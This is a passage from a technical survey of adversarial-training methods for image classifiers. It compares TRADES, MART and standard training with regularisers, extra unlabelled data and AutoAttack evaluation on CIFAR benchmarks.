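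An attack of this kind misses many adversarial examples even on ordinary networks. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) used 20 steps of PGD to increase the KL divergence on a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and the network kept 68.87% accuracy. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, similar networks kept between 50% and 54% under PGD-20 with cross-entropy. The attack's weakness is a plausible reason for the instability, because a weak training attack is easier to evade, but nobody seems to have isolated its effect. A low β may make the instability worse because the penalty is then too weak to flatten the loss surface, but still strong enough to favour networks whose adversarial examples the attack misses.

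Standard adversarial training has a similar failure when its attack takes only one step. Researchers call it catastrophic overfitting, and it too can appear in one run and not in another. Gomes compared two networks trained with FGSM at ε = 8/255:

| FGSM-trained network | Natural accuracy | FGSM | PGD-25 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| After catastrophic overfitting | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

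(All the figures are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a test on only 200 images.) The failed network resists the one-step attack it trained on and nothing stronger. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports the same collapse in FGSM training on a larger network. Accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three seeds, was 61.58% at ε = 4/255 and 0.00% at 8/255. The failure in TRADES is milder, since the unstable network above kept 10.4%, but it is harder to notice because an unstable TRADES network passes a ten-step test, whereas a few steps of PGD are enough to expose catastrophic overfitting.

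TRADES is stable in at least one sense. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) trained networks on images with completely random labels. Standard adversarial training could fail to converge, but TRADES converged, and the analysis found its gradients more stable. This is compatible with gradient masking, because the analysis looked at the gradients that update the weights, while gradient masking concerns the gradients with respect to the image.

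### The first-order stationary condition

To see whether an attack has failed, one can check whether the gradient at its final point still offers a way to increase the loss. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, turned this check into a number, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It is also the basis of Dynamic, one of the methods that MART competed against in its original paper. For an attacked image x′ with gradient g, it is

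$$c(x') = \max_{u \in B(x,\epsilon)} \langle u - x',\, g\rangle = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x' - x,\, g\rangle$$

where the angle brackets multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. The formula treats the loss as a flat slope and calculates how much it could still rise if the attacker moved to the best point in the ball. The value is never negative, and a value near zero means that the attack has converged.

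In the cat-and-dog example, the gradient of the cross-entropy on the clean image is about (−12, +4), so the absolute values of its entries add up to 16 and FOSC is 0.031 × 16, or about 0.50. After four steps, FOSC falls to 0.08. It is exactly zero at the corner where the attack ends, because every pixel value has moved as far as it can in the direction of its gradient.

Suppose the surface had a ripple at that corner, so that the gradient had the same size but pointed back towards the clean image. The second term of the formula would change sign, and FOSC would be 1.7. A large value therefore means the attack stopped at a point from which the loss still rises steeply. Li and colleagues use high values as a sign that a run has become unstable.

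Wang, Ma and colleagues tested FOSC on an eight-layer network for CIFAR-10. They sorted PGD-10 examples into 20 groups by FOSC value, from 0 to 0.1. The network had lower accuracy and higher loss on groups with lower values, and the relation was roughly linear. FOSC also distinguished training attacks with different step sizes, which reached almost the same loss at the attacked points but produced networks of different robustness.

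FOSC is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so on a network with very large logits, a failed attack appears to have converged perfectly. FOSC can therefore detect a rugged loss surface but not a flat one.

It also measures the attack rather than the network's robustness. Durgule (2026) urges similar caution about other measurements taken along the path of an attack in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*. In tests on Fashion-MNIST, small adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracy had similar average losses and similar agreement between successive gradients.

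*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a testing tool that also uses the name "FOSC" misleadingly, because its formula is just the average length of the gradient, with no term for the ball. In the toy example, that length is about 22 at the corner where the attack has fully converged, so the tool would raise a false alarm. The tool does flag one network from the RobustBench leaderboard, trained with a fast method, in which Gomes had found no signs of masking.

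### Self-healing and the repair with noise

In some unstable runs, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy closed again without intervention as training continued, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. Even in these runs, early stopping based on PGD accuracy may select a checkpoint from the unstable phase.

A repair inspired by self-healing monitors FOSC during training and adds Gaussian noise to the input images whenever FOSC rises above a threshold. The noise probably helps because it makes the network fit a small region around each image instead of a single point, which smooths out small fluctuations in the loss. The average difference between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 14.7 to 4.5 points, close to the 4.1 points of the normal run in the first table.

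This makes PGD a more reliable test, but a smaller difference does not by itself mean that the network has become more robust, because the difference also shrinks when PGD accuracy falls. Li and colleagues do not state the threshold, so other researchers would have to find one. Their simpler suggestions are to choose safer settings or to retrain when AutoAttack exposes a bad run. Adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights, did not eliminate the instability.

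### Adversarial logit pairing, an earlier case

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had already combined a loss on clean images with a penalty on how far the outputs move under attack. They trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images and added the squared distance between the two sets of logits:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y) + \mathrm{CE}(p(x'),y) + \lambda\,\|z(x) - z(x')\|_2^2$$

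This λ is the weight of their penalty and is unrelated to MART. On ImageNet, with ε = 16/255, they reported that the penalty raised robust accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9% against targeted attacks of at most ten steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released network with up to 1,000 steps, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, or 0.1% under untargeted attacks. Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface than an ordinary network's, and PGD needed more steps on it. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said the numbers in their paper came from other, unreleased networks.

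Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, reached a milder verdict. They point out that Engstrom and colleagues had tested a network trained on clean images plus the penalty, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend the mixture. They trained their own networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255 and attacked them with 400 steps of PGD and 100 restarts:

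| Training images | Robust accuracy without the penalty | Robust accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Half clean, half attacked | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| All attacked | 6.7% | 6.4% |

The penalty may therefore add a little robustness to mixed training, but none when all the images are attacked. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the 3.2-point gain was real or came from a distorted loss surface. Two other methods from the same original paper need less computation but did much worse. The accuracy of one of them, which keeps the logits small, fell from 27.0% under a ten-step attack to 1.7% under the strongest attack.

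Researchers kept working on adversarial logit pairing after it lost its claim to the best results on ImageNet. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) reinterpreted it as one of several ways to restrain a network's logits, and *Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing* (2020) tried to improve it.

Engstrom and colleagues gave two reasons to expect logit pairing to fail, and only one applies to TRADES. The first is that the loss includes clean images, which departs from the min-max problem of standard adversarial training. The TRADES loss also includes clean images, but its released network still keeps about 53% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a clean loss does not prevent real robustness. The second is that the ImageNet networks were trained against targeted attacks, which do not search for the worst point in the ball. TRADES does search for the largest change in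 the prediction, and normally finds a large enough change to produce a robust network. When that search fails, the result resembles the failure of logit pairing, with a rugged loss surface and PGD accuracy that is too high.

### How far the finding reaches

Li and colleagues used only ResNet-18 networks and mostly a constant learning rate, which few people use to train a final network. Other groups' results suggest that unstable runs are rare under common settings on CIFAR-10. The three TRADES runs by Yang and colleagues and the five by Pang and colleagues varied little under AutoAttack, and a single unstable run would have been obvious in either set.

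The released WideResNet also looks normal. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found the same gap of about two points between a cross-entropy attack and AutoAttack that Croce and Hein found, so the instability does not explain the main published results for TRADES. It matters more on CIFAR-100, at low values of β, and wherever a paper reports one run tested only with PGD.

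AutoAttack would catch the unstable runs described here, but it can also overstate robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov et al., 2025) describes a randomised ensemble of networks that kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an attack designed for that ensemble. The ensemble was a far more unusual defence than a ResNet-18, but the unstable TRADES network's 10.4% is still only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

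No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. Talluri cites it as a warning about TRADES settings but adds no new training runs.

There also seems to be no comparable study of MART. Its attack uses the true label and starts from a random point anywhere in the ball, and its main loss trains the network to classify the attacked images correctly, so it may be less prone to this failure. The only direct evidence comes from one released network, for which Gomes measured 62.0% accuracy under PGD-25, 67.0% under the gradient-free SPSA attack and 56.5% under AutoAttack, and saw no signs of masking. Even with a stronger check than SPSA, one network could not show how often other seeds would fail.

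## Combining the losses with regularisers and soft labels

Someone who trains with TRADES or MART can also perturb the network's weights, average them over time, add another penalty, or replace the labels with softer targets. These additions, called regularisers, are meant to stop the network from fitting its training images too closely. The KL term in both losses already does some of this, so an added regulariser may be redundant. A fair test is to make the same addition to standard adversarial training and compare the networks under AutoAttack.

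### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues started from the gap between training and test robustness. After 200 epochs of standard adversarial training, a variant of ResNet-18 resisted PGD on 84% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 43% of the test images. The gap grew as the loss became sharper, meaning that small changes to the weights increased the loss more. TRADES, MART and early stopping all gave a flatter loss and a smaller gap than standard adversarial training run for all 200 epochs.

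Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains for flatness directly. Alongside the attack on each image, it searches for a small change v to the weights θ that raises the loss on the whole batch:

$$\min_\theta \max_{v} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in B(x_i,\epsilon)} \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x_i';\theta+v),y_i\big), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|\theta_l\| \text{ for every layer } l$$

Suppose two settings of the weights both have a loss of 0.50, but the worst allowed change to the weights raises it to 0.90 at one and 0.55 at the other. The two are equal under the ordinary training objective, but the AWP objective is lower at the second, where the loss is flatter. The limit on the change is relative to the size of each layer's weights because, in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged. In the main experiments γ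 is 0.005, so each layer's weights move by at most half a per cent of their size.

For each batch, training has three steps:

1. Attack the images with ten steps of PGD.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and take one gradient step on the weights that *raises* the loss. This gives v.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at θ + v, take the usual step to reduce the loss, and subtract v again.

With TRADES, the attack in step 1 raises the KL divergence, and steps 2 and 3 use the full TRADES loss, including the cross-entropy on clean images. With MART, the attack raises the cross-entropy, and steps 2 and 3 use the MART loss. AWP adds about 8% to the training time. Random changes to the weights are a poor substitute. They had to be more than 100 times as large as AWP's to flatten the loss, and at that size they made the network hard to train.

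These are the results for WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, at the best checkpoint for each attack:

| Loss | Natural accuracy, without → with AWP | PGD-20, without → with | AutoAttack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.07% → 85.57% | 56.10% → 58.14% | 52.60% → 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% → 85.36% | 56.33% → 59.27% | 53.08% → 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% → 84.43% | 58.56% → 60.68% | 51.10% → 54.23% |

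Under AutoAttack, AWP adds 1.4 points to standard training and 3.1 to each of the other losses. That difference is doubtful because some of the baselines seem to come from older networks. Croce and Hein measured the same 53.08% for TRADES on the released network, and MART's natural accuracy and PGD-20 result match the original MART paper to two decimals. If those networks were trained with other settings, AWP is not the only thing that changed. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained later averaged 54.31% for TRADES and 51.84% for MART. Against those averages, AWP adds 1.9 and 2.4 points, much closer to its effect on standard training.

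Much of AWP's benefit comes from preventing robust overfitting, the fall in test robustness late in training. On the ResNet-18 variant with standard adversarial training, AWP raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.6 points at the best checkpoint (from 52.79% to 55.39%) and by 10.3 points at the last (from 44.44% to 54.73%). It also lowered natural accuracy by 3.6 points at the best checkpoint. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise attributes the gain mainly to less overfitting. It found that large weight perturbations reduce robustness even at the best checkpoint, and suggests that the network then uses too much of its capacity to withstand changes to its weights.

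### Weight averaging and parameter interpolation

Training moves the weights around from epoch to epoch, and an average over many epochs is usually steadier than any single copy. A common form of weight averaging keeps a running average beside the network:

$$\bar\theta_n = a\,\bar\theta_{n-1} + (1-a)\,\theta_n$$

Here θₙ denotes the weights after epoch n, and a is the share given to the old average. Training continues from θₙ rather than from the average, which replaces the weights only at the end.

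Parameter interpolation, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses the same formula but starts the next epoch from the average. The share a also grows during training, as (n + 1)/(n + 10). Since epoch n now begins at $\bar\theta_{n-1}$, the formula rearranges to

$$\bar\theta_n - \bar\theta_{n-1} = \frac{9}{n+10}\,\big(\theta_n - \bar\theta_{n-1}\big)$$

The network therefore keeps 82% of its movement in the first epoch, 45% in the tenth and 7% in the 120th. This resembles an extra cut in the learning rate, applied between epochs. Liu and colleagues prove that the interpolated network's predictions stay closer to those of the previous epoch when a is near 1. This result almost follows from the formula and does not show that the network is more robust.

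They added interpolation to all three losses on a WideResNet-32-10, with these results under AutoAttack:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, without → with interpolation | CIFAR-100, without → with interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.78% → 48.35% | 23.99% → 29.47% |
| TRADES | 50.38% → 53.73% | 26.76% → 29.25% |
| MART | 49.58% → 52.84% | 26.46% → 28.79% |

Interpolation improves standard training by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 but by 5.5 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 baseline looks odd because its accuracy is only 1.0 point lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, whereas the gap for the same group's ResNet-18 is 4.0 points. With a similar gap, the baseline's AutoAttack accuracy would be about 45%, and interpolation would add about 3.5 points, as it does for TRADES and MART.

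Liu and colleagues also tested three vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. All three were pretrained on ImageNet and used an existing technique that masks parts of the gradients or perturbations during training. Interpolation raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.7 to 2.9 points for every combination of network and loss. The gain was smallest with TRADES on all three networks.

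The same paper introduces a penalty that borrows MART's soft weight and applies it to logits z scaled to unit length:

$$\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\left\| \frac{z(x)}{\|z(x)\|_2} - \frac{z(x')}{\|z(x')\|_2} \right\|_2^2$$

Because the logits are scaled, the penalty compares their pattern and ignores their overall size. Adding the penalty to standard training on ResNet-18 raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.33% to 46.60%. On the WideResNet with interpolation, it raised accuracy from 48.35% to 53.83%, about the same as interpolation with TRADES. It is unclear why the penalty helps so much more there. On CIFAR-100, adding it to interpolation raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

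### Consistency across augmentations

Most training procedures alter each picture at random before using it, usually by cropping and flipping it. AutoAugment makes stronger changes, for example to colour and contrast. In Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, the training procedure makes two random versions of each picture, x₁ and x₂, attacks them separately, and penalises any difference between the two predictions under attack. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each prediction with their average m:

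$$\mathrm{JS}(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

Combined with MART, the loss for one picture is

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big[\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x_i'),y\big) + \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x_i)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i')\big)\Big] + \mu\,\mathrm{JS}\big(\hat p(x_1')\,\|\,\hat p(x_2')\big)$$

The TRADES version replaces the square bracket with the TRADES loss on xᵢ. The weight μ is 1, or 2 for TRADES and MART on the larger network. The hat means the logits are doubled before the softmax, which sharpens a prediction of 0.60 and 0.40 into 0.69 and 0.31. Tack and colleagues double the logits because adversarially trained networks tend to be unconfident.

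The KL term in MART compares a clean image with its attacked copy, while the new term compares two attacked versions of the same image. It compares them after the attack because the direction of an attack reveals which classes the network confuses. In 77% of successful attacks, the new prediction was the wrong class with the highest probability on the clean image. With standard training and AutoAugment, adding the new term raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 55.18% to 56.38%. Comparing the two versions without attacking them lowered it to 53.11%.

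The results below are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The ResNet-18 is again a variant, the WideResNet is a WideResNet-34-10, and the best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under PGD-10.

| Network | Loss | Best checkpoint, without → with consistency | Last checkpoint, without → with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 47.63% → 49.05% | 40.43% → 48.57% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 49.32% → 49.01% | 46.32% → 47.68% |
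| ResNet-18 | MART | 46.74% → 48.95% | 43.46% → 48.91% |
| WideResNet | Standard | 51.24% → 54.08% | 45.62% → 52.36% |
| WideResNet | TRADES | 53.02% → 53.11% | 46.17% → 51.94% |
| WideResNet | MART | 50.62% → 53.33% | 44.96% → 52.41% |

For TRADES, consistency adds almost nothing to the robustness of an early-stopped network, but it raises natural accuracy by 1.4 points on ResNet-18 and 3.6 on the WideResNet. At the last checkpoint, its benefit is roughly proportional to the amount of overfitting. On ResNet-18, standard training loses 7.2 points after its peak and TRADES only 3.0, and consistency recovers far more for standard training. On the WideResNet, all three losses overfit by 6 or 7 points and gain about equally from consistency.

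The comparison is confounded because the networks trained with the consistency penalty also used AutoAugment, while the others used only crops and flips. Tack and colleagues separated the two effects for standard adversarial training on ResNet-18. Under 100 steps of PGD at the last checkpoint, AutoAugment alone raised accuracy from 44.86% to 55.18%, so adding the penalty accounted for only 1.2 points of the total 11.5-point gain. Their main comparison does not separate the effects for TRADES or MART.

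Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, found instead that AutoAugment on its own lowered robust accuracy under GAMA, a strong attack, from 50.00% to 48.11% on ResNet-18 and from 55.58% to 53.99% on WideResNet-34-10. Their training method already smoothed the weights, so perhaps little overfitting remained for AutoAugment to prevent. They point to the large difference in pixel values between augmented and ordinary test images, which matters more under attack because attacks act on pixels.

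Their solution, DAJAT, combines several regularisers with TRADES. Each picture appears once with simple changes, x₀, and usually twice with AutoAugment, x₁ and x₂. With v again the weight perturbation, the loss is

$$\frac13\sum_{i=0}^{2} L_{\text{TRADES}}(x_i;\theta+v) + \mathrm{JS}\big(p(x_0),p(x_1),p(x_2)\big)$$

where the predictions in the second term also come from the perturbed weights. The method averages the weights as well, and keeps separate batch-normalisation layers for the simple and the strongly altered pictures, so that AutoAugment does not distort the statistics used at test time. Unlike the penalty of Tack and colleagues, the JS term compares unattacked pictures. Addepalli and colleagues report a better balance of accuracy and robustness than earlier methods on the same networks. The method starts from TRADES, so it cannot tell us whether standard training would have done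 as well. They do remark that, after careful tuning, the two losses perform comparably.

### Softer labels and the KL term

An ordinary label assigns probability 1 to the true class. Label smoothing takes away a small share s and divides it equally among all K classes:

$$t_y = 1 - s + \frac{s}{K}, \qquad t_k = \frac{s}{K} \text{ for } k \neq y$$

With s = 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each other class. Self-distillation instead obtains its soft targets from a teacher, an earlier network of the same design. In a simple form, with $p^T$ for the teacher's prediction and b for its weight, the loss is

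$$(1-b)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big) + b\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^T(x')\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

Unlike label smoothing, a teacher can indicate that a particular cat looks more like a dog than a truck.

The KL term in TRADES and MART has a similar effect. On the attacked logits, its gradient is that of a cross-entropy whose label is the network's own clean prediction p. Suppose that a loss consists of cross-entropy with target t on the attacked image, plus w times the KL term. With q for the attacked prediction, the gradient on logit j is

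$$(q_j - t_j) + w\,(q_j - p_j) = (1+w)\left(q_j - \frac{t_j + w\,p_j}{1+w}\right)$$

The two terms therefore pull q towards a single blended target. In MART, w is λ(1 − p_y(x)). In the earlier example of a misclassified image, the clean prediction was 0.20 for the true class, 0.70 for a wrong one and 0.10 for the third. With λ = 6, w is 4.8, and the blended target is 0.34, 0.58 and 0.08. (This leaves out MART's margin term, which pushes harder against the wrong class.) This target is already far softer than a label with any usual amount of smoothing. Replacing t with a smoothed label changes only the label's part of the blend, which here has a weight of 1/5.8.

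TRADES has no cross-entropy term on the attacked image. The network's prediction on the clean image is the only target for the attacked one, so the network in effect acts as its own teacher. A smoothed label is used only in the loss on the clean image, where it discourages probabilities above 0.91. Adversarially trained networks are already less confident than ordinary ones, so this limit may make little difference. A separate teacher can still add information when its predictions differ from the network's own, for example because it classifies more clean images correctly.

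Softer targets can also make a network look more robust under PGD than it is, because they lower its confidence and so weaken attacks based on cross-entropy. Label smoothing had this effect in tests by Ma and colleagues.

The consistency experiments contain an even clearer case. Tack and colleagues tried other measures of difference in the TRADES version on ResNet-18, and tested the fully trained networks:

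| Consistency penalty added to TRADES | PGD with 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.83% | 46.32% |
| Squared difference | 54.32% | 47.30% |
| KL divergence | 53.58% | 43.25% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 55.00% | 47.68% |

The KL version appears 2.8 points better than plain TRADES under PGD but is 3.1 points worse under AutoAttack. Its average confidence on clean images was 0.37, compared with more than 0.56 for the other networks. Tack and colleagues suspect that the low confidence caused the weakness.

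Even the Jensen–Shannon version widens the gap between accuracy under PGD-20 and under AutoAttack. At the best checkpoint of the WideResNet, consistency regularisation raised MART's accuracy by 7.7 points under PGD-20 (from 57.28% to 64.95%) but by only 2.7 points under AutoAttack. With consistency regularisation, MART is 3.8 points more accurate than standard training under PGD-20 and 0.8 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

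Few results compare self-distillation across the three losses. Liu and colleagues describe a method that combines self-distillation with weight averaging as closely related to theirs, but do not use it as a baseline. Tack and colleagues left this method out because it requires training additional networks first. There is also no matched comparison of the three losses with label smoothing under AutoAttack.

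### Guidance from a naturally trained network

A teacher need not be robust. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, use one that learns from clean images only. Their method, LBGAT, trains a natural network with logits zⁿ and a robust network with logits zʳ at the same time:

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(z^r(x'),\,z^n(x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(p^n(x),y\big)$$

The first term is the mean squared difference between the robust network's logits on the attacked image and the natural network's logits on the clean one. Minimising it updates both networks, so the natural network also moves towards predictions the robust one can match. With a fixed teacher, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher (89.00% compared with 87.08%) but accuracy under PGD-20 was lower (55.40% compared with 56.60%). The fixed teacher was an ensemble of larger networks, so the comparison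 is not exact.

The robust network never uses the true label in its own loss. When Cui and colleagues added a cross-entropy term for it, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 57.55% to 55.50%. To combine the method with TRADES, they replace the cross-entropy in TRADES with the two terms above and keep a KL term:

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(z^r(x'),\,z^n(x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(p^n(x),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^r(x')\,\|\,p^r(x)\big)$$

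They trained WideResNet-34-10 networks with a ResNet-18 as the natural network, and tested them at ε = 0.031:

| Dataset | Method | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 52.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | Guidance, β = 0 | 88.22% | 57.55% | 52.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | Guidance, β = 6 | 81.98% | 57.78% | 53.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES, β = 6 | 56.50% | 30.93% | 26.87% |
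| CIFAR-100 | Guidance, β = 0 | 70.03% | 33.01% | 27.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | Guidance, β = 6 | 60.43% | 35.50% | 29.34% |

The main advantage of guidance is that, without the KL term, it matches the robustness of TRADES and has higher clean accuracy, by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 on CIFAR-100. Its gains in robustness are smaller under AutoAttack, the stronger test. On CIFAR-100 with β = 6, guidance leads TRADES by 4.6 points under PGD-20 and by 2.5 under AutoAttack.

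On CIFAR-10, the guidance method of Cui and colleagues overlaps almost completely with the KL term, although they write that it does not overlap with other forms of adversarial training. Adding the KL term to guidance raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.3 points and lowers natural accuracy by 6.2. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding changes are a gain of 2.3 points and a loss of 9.6. One possible reason for the difference is that on CIFAR-100 a natural network has learned more that a robust one has not. An ordinarily trained network was 22 points more accurate on clean images than TRADES there, compared with 11 on CIFAR-10, so the two soft targets probably differ more.

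They did not combine guidance with MART, so its effect there is unknown.

### Do the leads over standard training survive?

If the gains from a loss and a regulariser simply added up, TRADES or MART would have the same lead over standard training with and without the regulariser. A smaller lead with the regulariser means that the combined gain is less than the sum of the separate gains. The table shows these leads in percentage points under AutoAttack, all measured at the best checkpoint.

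| Regulariser | Network and dataset | TRADES lead, without → with | MART lead, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 → 2.1 | −1.5 → 0.2 |
| Interpolation | WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-10 | 2.6 → 5.4 | 1.8 → 4.5 |
| Interpolation | WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-100 | 2.8 → −0.2 | 2.5 → −0.7 |
| Interpolation | ConViT-B transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.1 → 0.5 | −0.7 → −0.7 |
| Interpolation | ViT-B transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 → 0.3 | −0.7 → −1.2 |
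| Interpolation | DeiT-S transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.5 → 0.8 | 0.0 → −0.3 |
| Consistency | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 → 0.0 | −0.9 → −0.1 |
| Consistency | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 1.8 → −1.0 | −0.6 → −0.8 |

TRADES keeps its lead over standard training when both are combined with AWP, loses it with consistency, and has mixed results with interpolation. Its gains overlap most clearly with those of consistency: on the WideResNet, TRADES alone adds 1.8 points to standard training and consistency alone adds 2.8, but together they add only 1.9. The gains from TRADES and interpolation also overlap, strongly on CIFAR-100 and slightly on the transformers.

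The two rows in which the TRADES lead grows both have doubtful baselines. With the TRADES networks of Yang and colleagues as the baseline, the lead before AWP would be 1.7 points, so AWP would hardly change it. On the WideResNet-32-10, a standard baseline of about 45% on CIFAR-10 would make the lead before interpolation roughly 5.5 points, again about the same as afterwards. The lead after interpolation is itself hard to trust, because the standard network of Liu and colleagues has only 48.35% robust accuracy even with interpolation, less than the unregularised standard WideResNets of the other two groups (51.24% and 52.60%).

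MART has no reliable lead over standard training. When both use the same regulariser, MART leads by more than a fraction of a point only in the row with that weak standard network. Consistency helps MART more than it helps TRADES, but MART starts from a lower score. The MART networks are 0.5 to 1.9 points behind their TRADES counterparts with AWP and interpolation, and level with them when both use consistency.

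Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here. Tack and colleagues repeated standard training with five seeds, and AutoAttack accuracy varied by about 0.3 points without consistency regularisation and 0.1 with it. They did not report this variation for TRADES or MART when they compared the three losses.

Each of these experiments adds one regulariser to several losses, or several regularisers to one loss. No published experiment seems to test every combination of AWP, averaging, consistency and soft labels with all three losses, using repeated seeds and AutoAttack. Tack and colleagues come closest by comparing AWP and consistency, but they test each separately and only with standard training. On ResNet-18, AWP gave 49.60% robust and 80.34% natural accuracy, while consistency gave 48.57% and 86.45%.

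## Combining the losses with more data and other defences

The regularisers in the previous section mainly stop a network from overfitting its 50,000 training images. Adding more images addresses overfitting directly, and has raised robust accuracy far more than any change of loss. The main recipes for adding images train with TRADES, although only one of them began by testing TRADES against the alternatives.

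### Robust self-training

Unlabelled photographs are plentiful, while labelled ones are expensive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proposed robust self-training (RST), which labels the extra images automatically:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images, without any attacks.
2. Use this network to assign each unlabelled image its most probable class, called a pseudo-label.
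3. Train a new network with the TRADES loss on both sets of images.

With n labelled images x, m unlabelled images u and pseudo-labels ỹ, step 3 minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{TRADES}}(x_i,y_i) + w\sum_{j=1}^{m} L_{\text{TRADES}}(u_j,\tilde y_j)$$

where w sets the weight of the extra images. The first network only ever labels unattacked images, so it doesn't need to be robust and can be as accurate as ordinary training allows. In this case it classified 96.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with about 85% for a typical TRADES network.

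The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Most images in that collection show things outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else. They removed near copies of the test images and kept the 50,000 images per class that the classifier was most confident about.

With these 500,000 images and β = 6, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 89.7% natural accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy under a tuned PGD attack. The released TRADES network, which is larger, reached 84.9% and 55.4%. A TRADES network of the same size that Carmon and colleagues trained without the extra images reached 84.5% and 54.1%. The extra images therefore raised both kinds of accuracy, which no choice of β can do. Under AutoAttack, RST's robust accuracy is still 6.5 points higher than that of the released TRADES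 network.

Pseudo-labels are sometimes wrong, and a simple model shows why this may not matter much. Suppose that each input is yμ + ε, where the label y is −1 or +1, μ is a fixed vector and ε is Gaussian noise. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, and the best direction for θ is μ. If self-training sets θ to the average of the extra inputs multiplied by their pseudo-labels, then

$$\theta = \Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} \tilde y_j\,y_j\Big)\mu + \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\tilde y_j\,\varepsilon_j$$

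As m grows, the noise averages out and θ points in the direction of μ. The bracket measures how well the pseudo-labels agree with the true ones. The proof only requires this value to be at least 1/6, which means that at least 58% of the pseudo-labels are correct. Wrong labels make θ shorter, but its length does not affect the predictions. Errors are not guaranteed to cancel like this in a deep network.

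An experiment on SVHN supports the idea. SVHN includes about 531,000 extra images with true labels, so researchers can hide the labels and measure how much accuracy is lost. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels, so almost all of the benefit came from the images themselves. However, these extra images are easy to classify, so their pseudo-labels are probably unusually accurate. *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019) reports that, for a fixed number of unlabelled images, better pseudo-labels raise both natural and robust accuracy.

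The images also have to be relevant. Carmon and colleagues found that adding only random images from the collection they had selected from gave a smaller network a negligible gain in robustness over training without extra data. The network still became noticeably more robust when they replaced just half of their selected images with random ones.

### Using the penalty without labels

The KL term in TRADES does not contain the label, so one could skip the pseudo-labels and simply penalise changes in the prediction on unlabelled images. This is known as consistency training. Carmon and colleagues tried it with the same 500,000 images, using the full TRADES loss on the labelled images and only the KL term on the rest:

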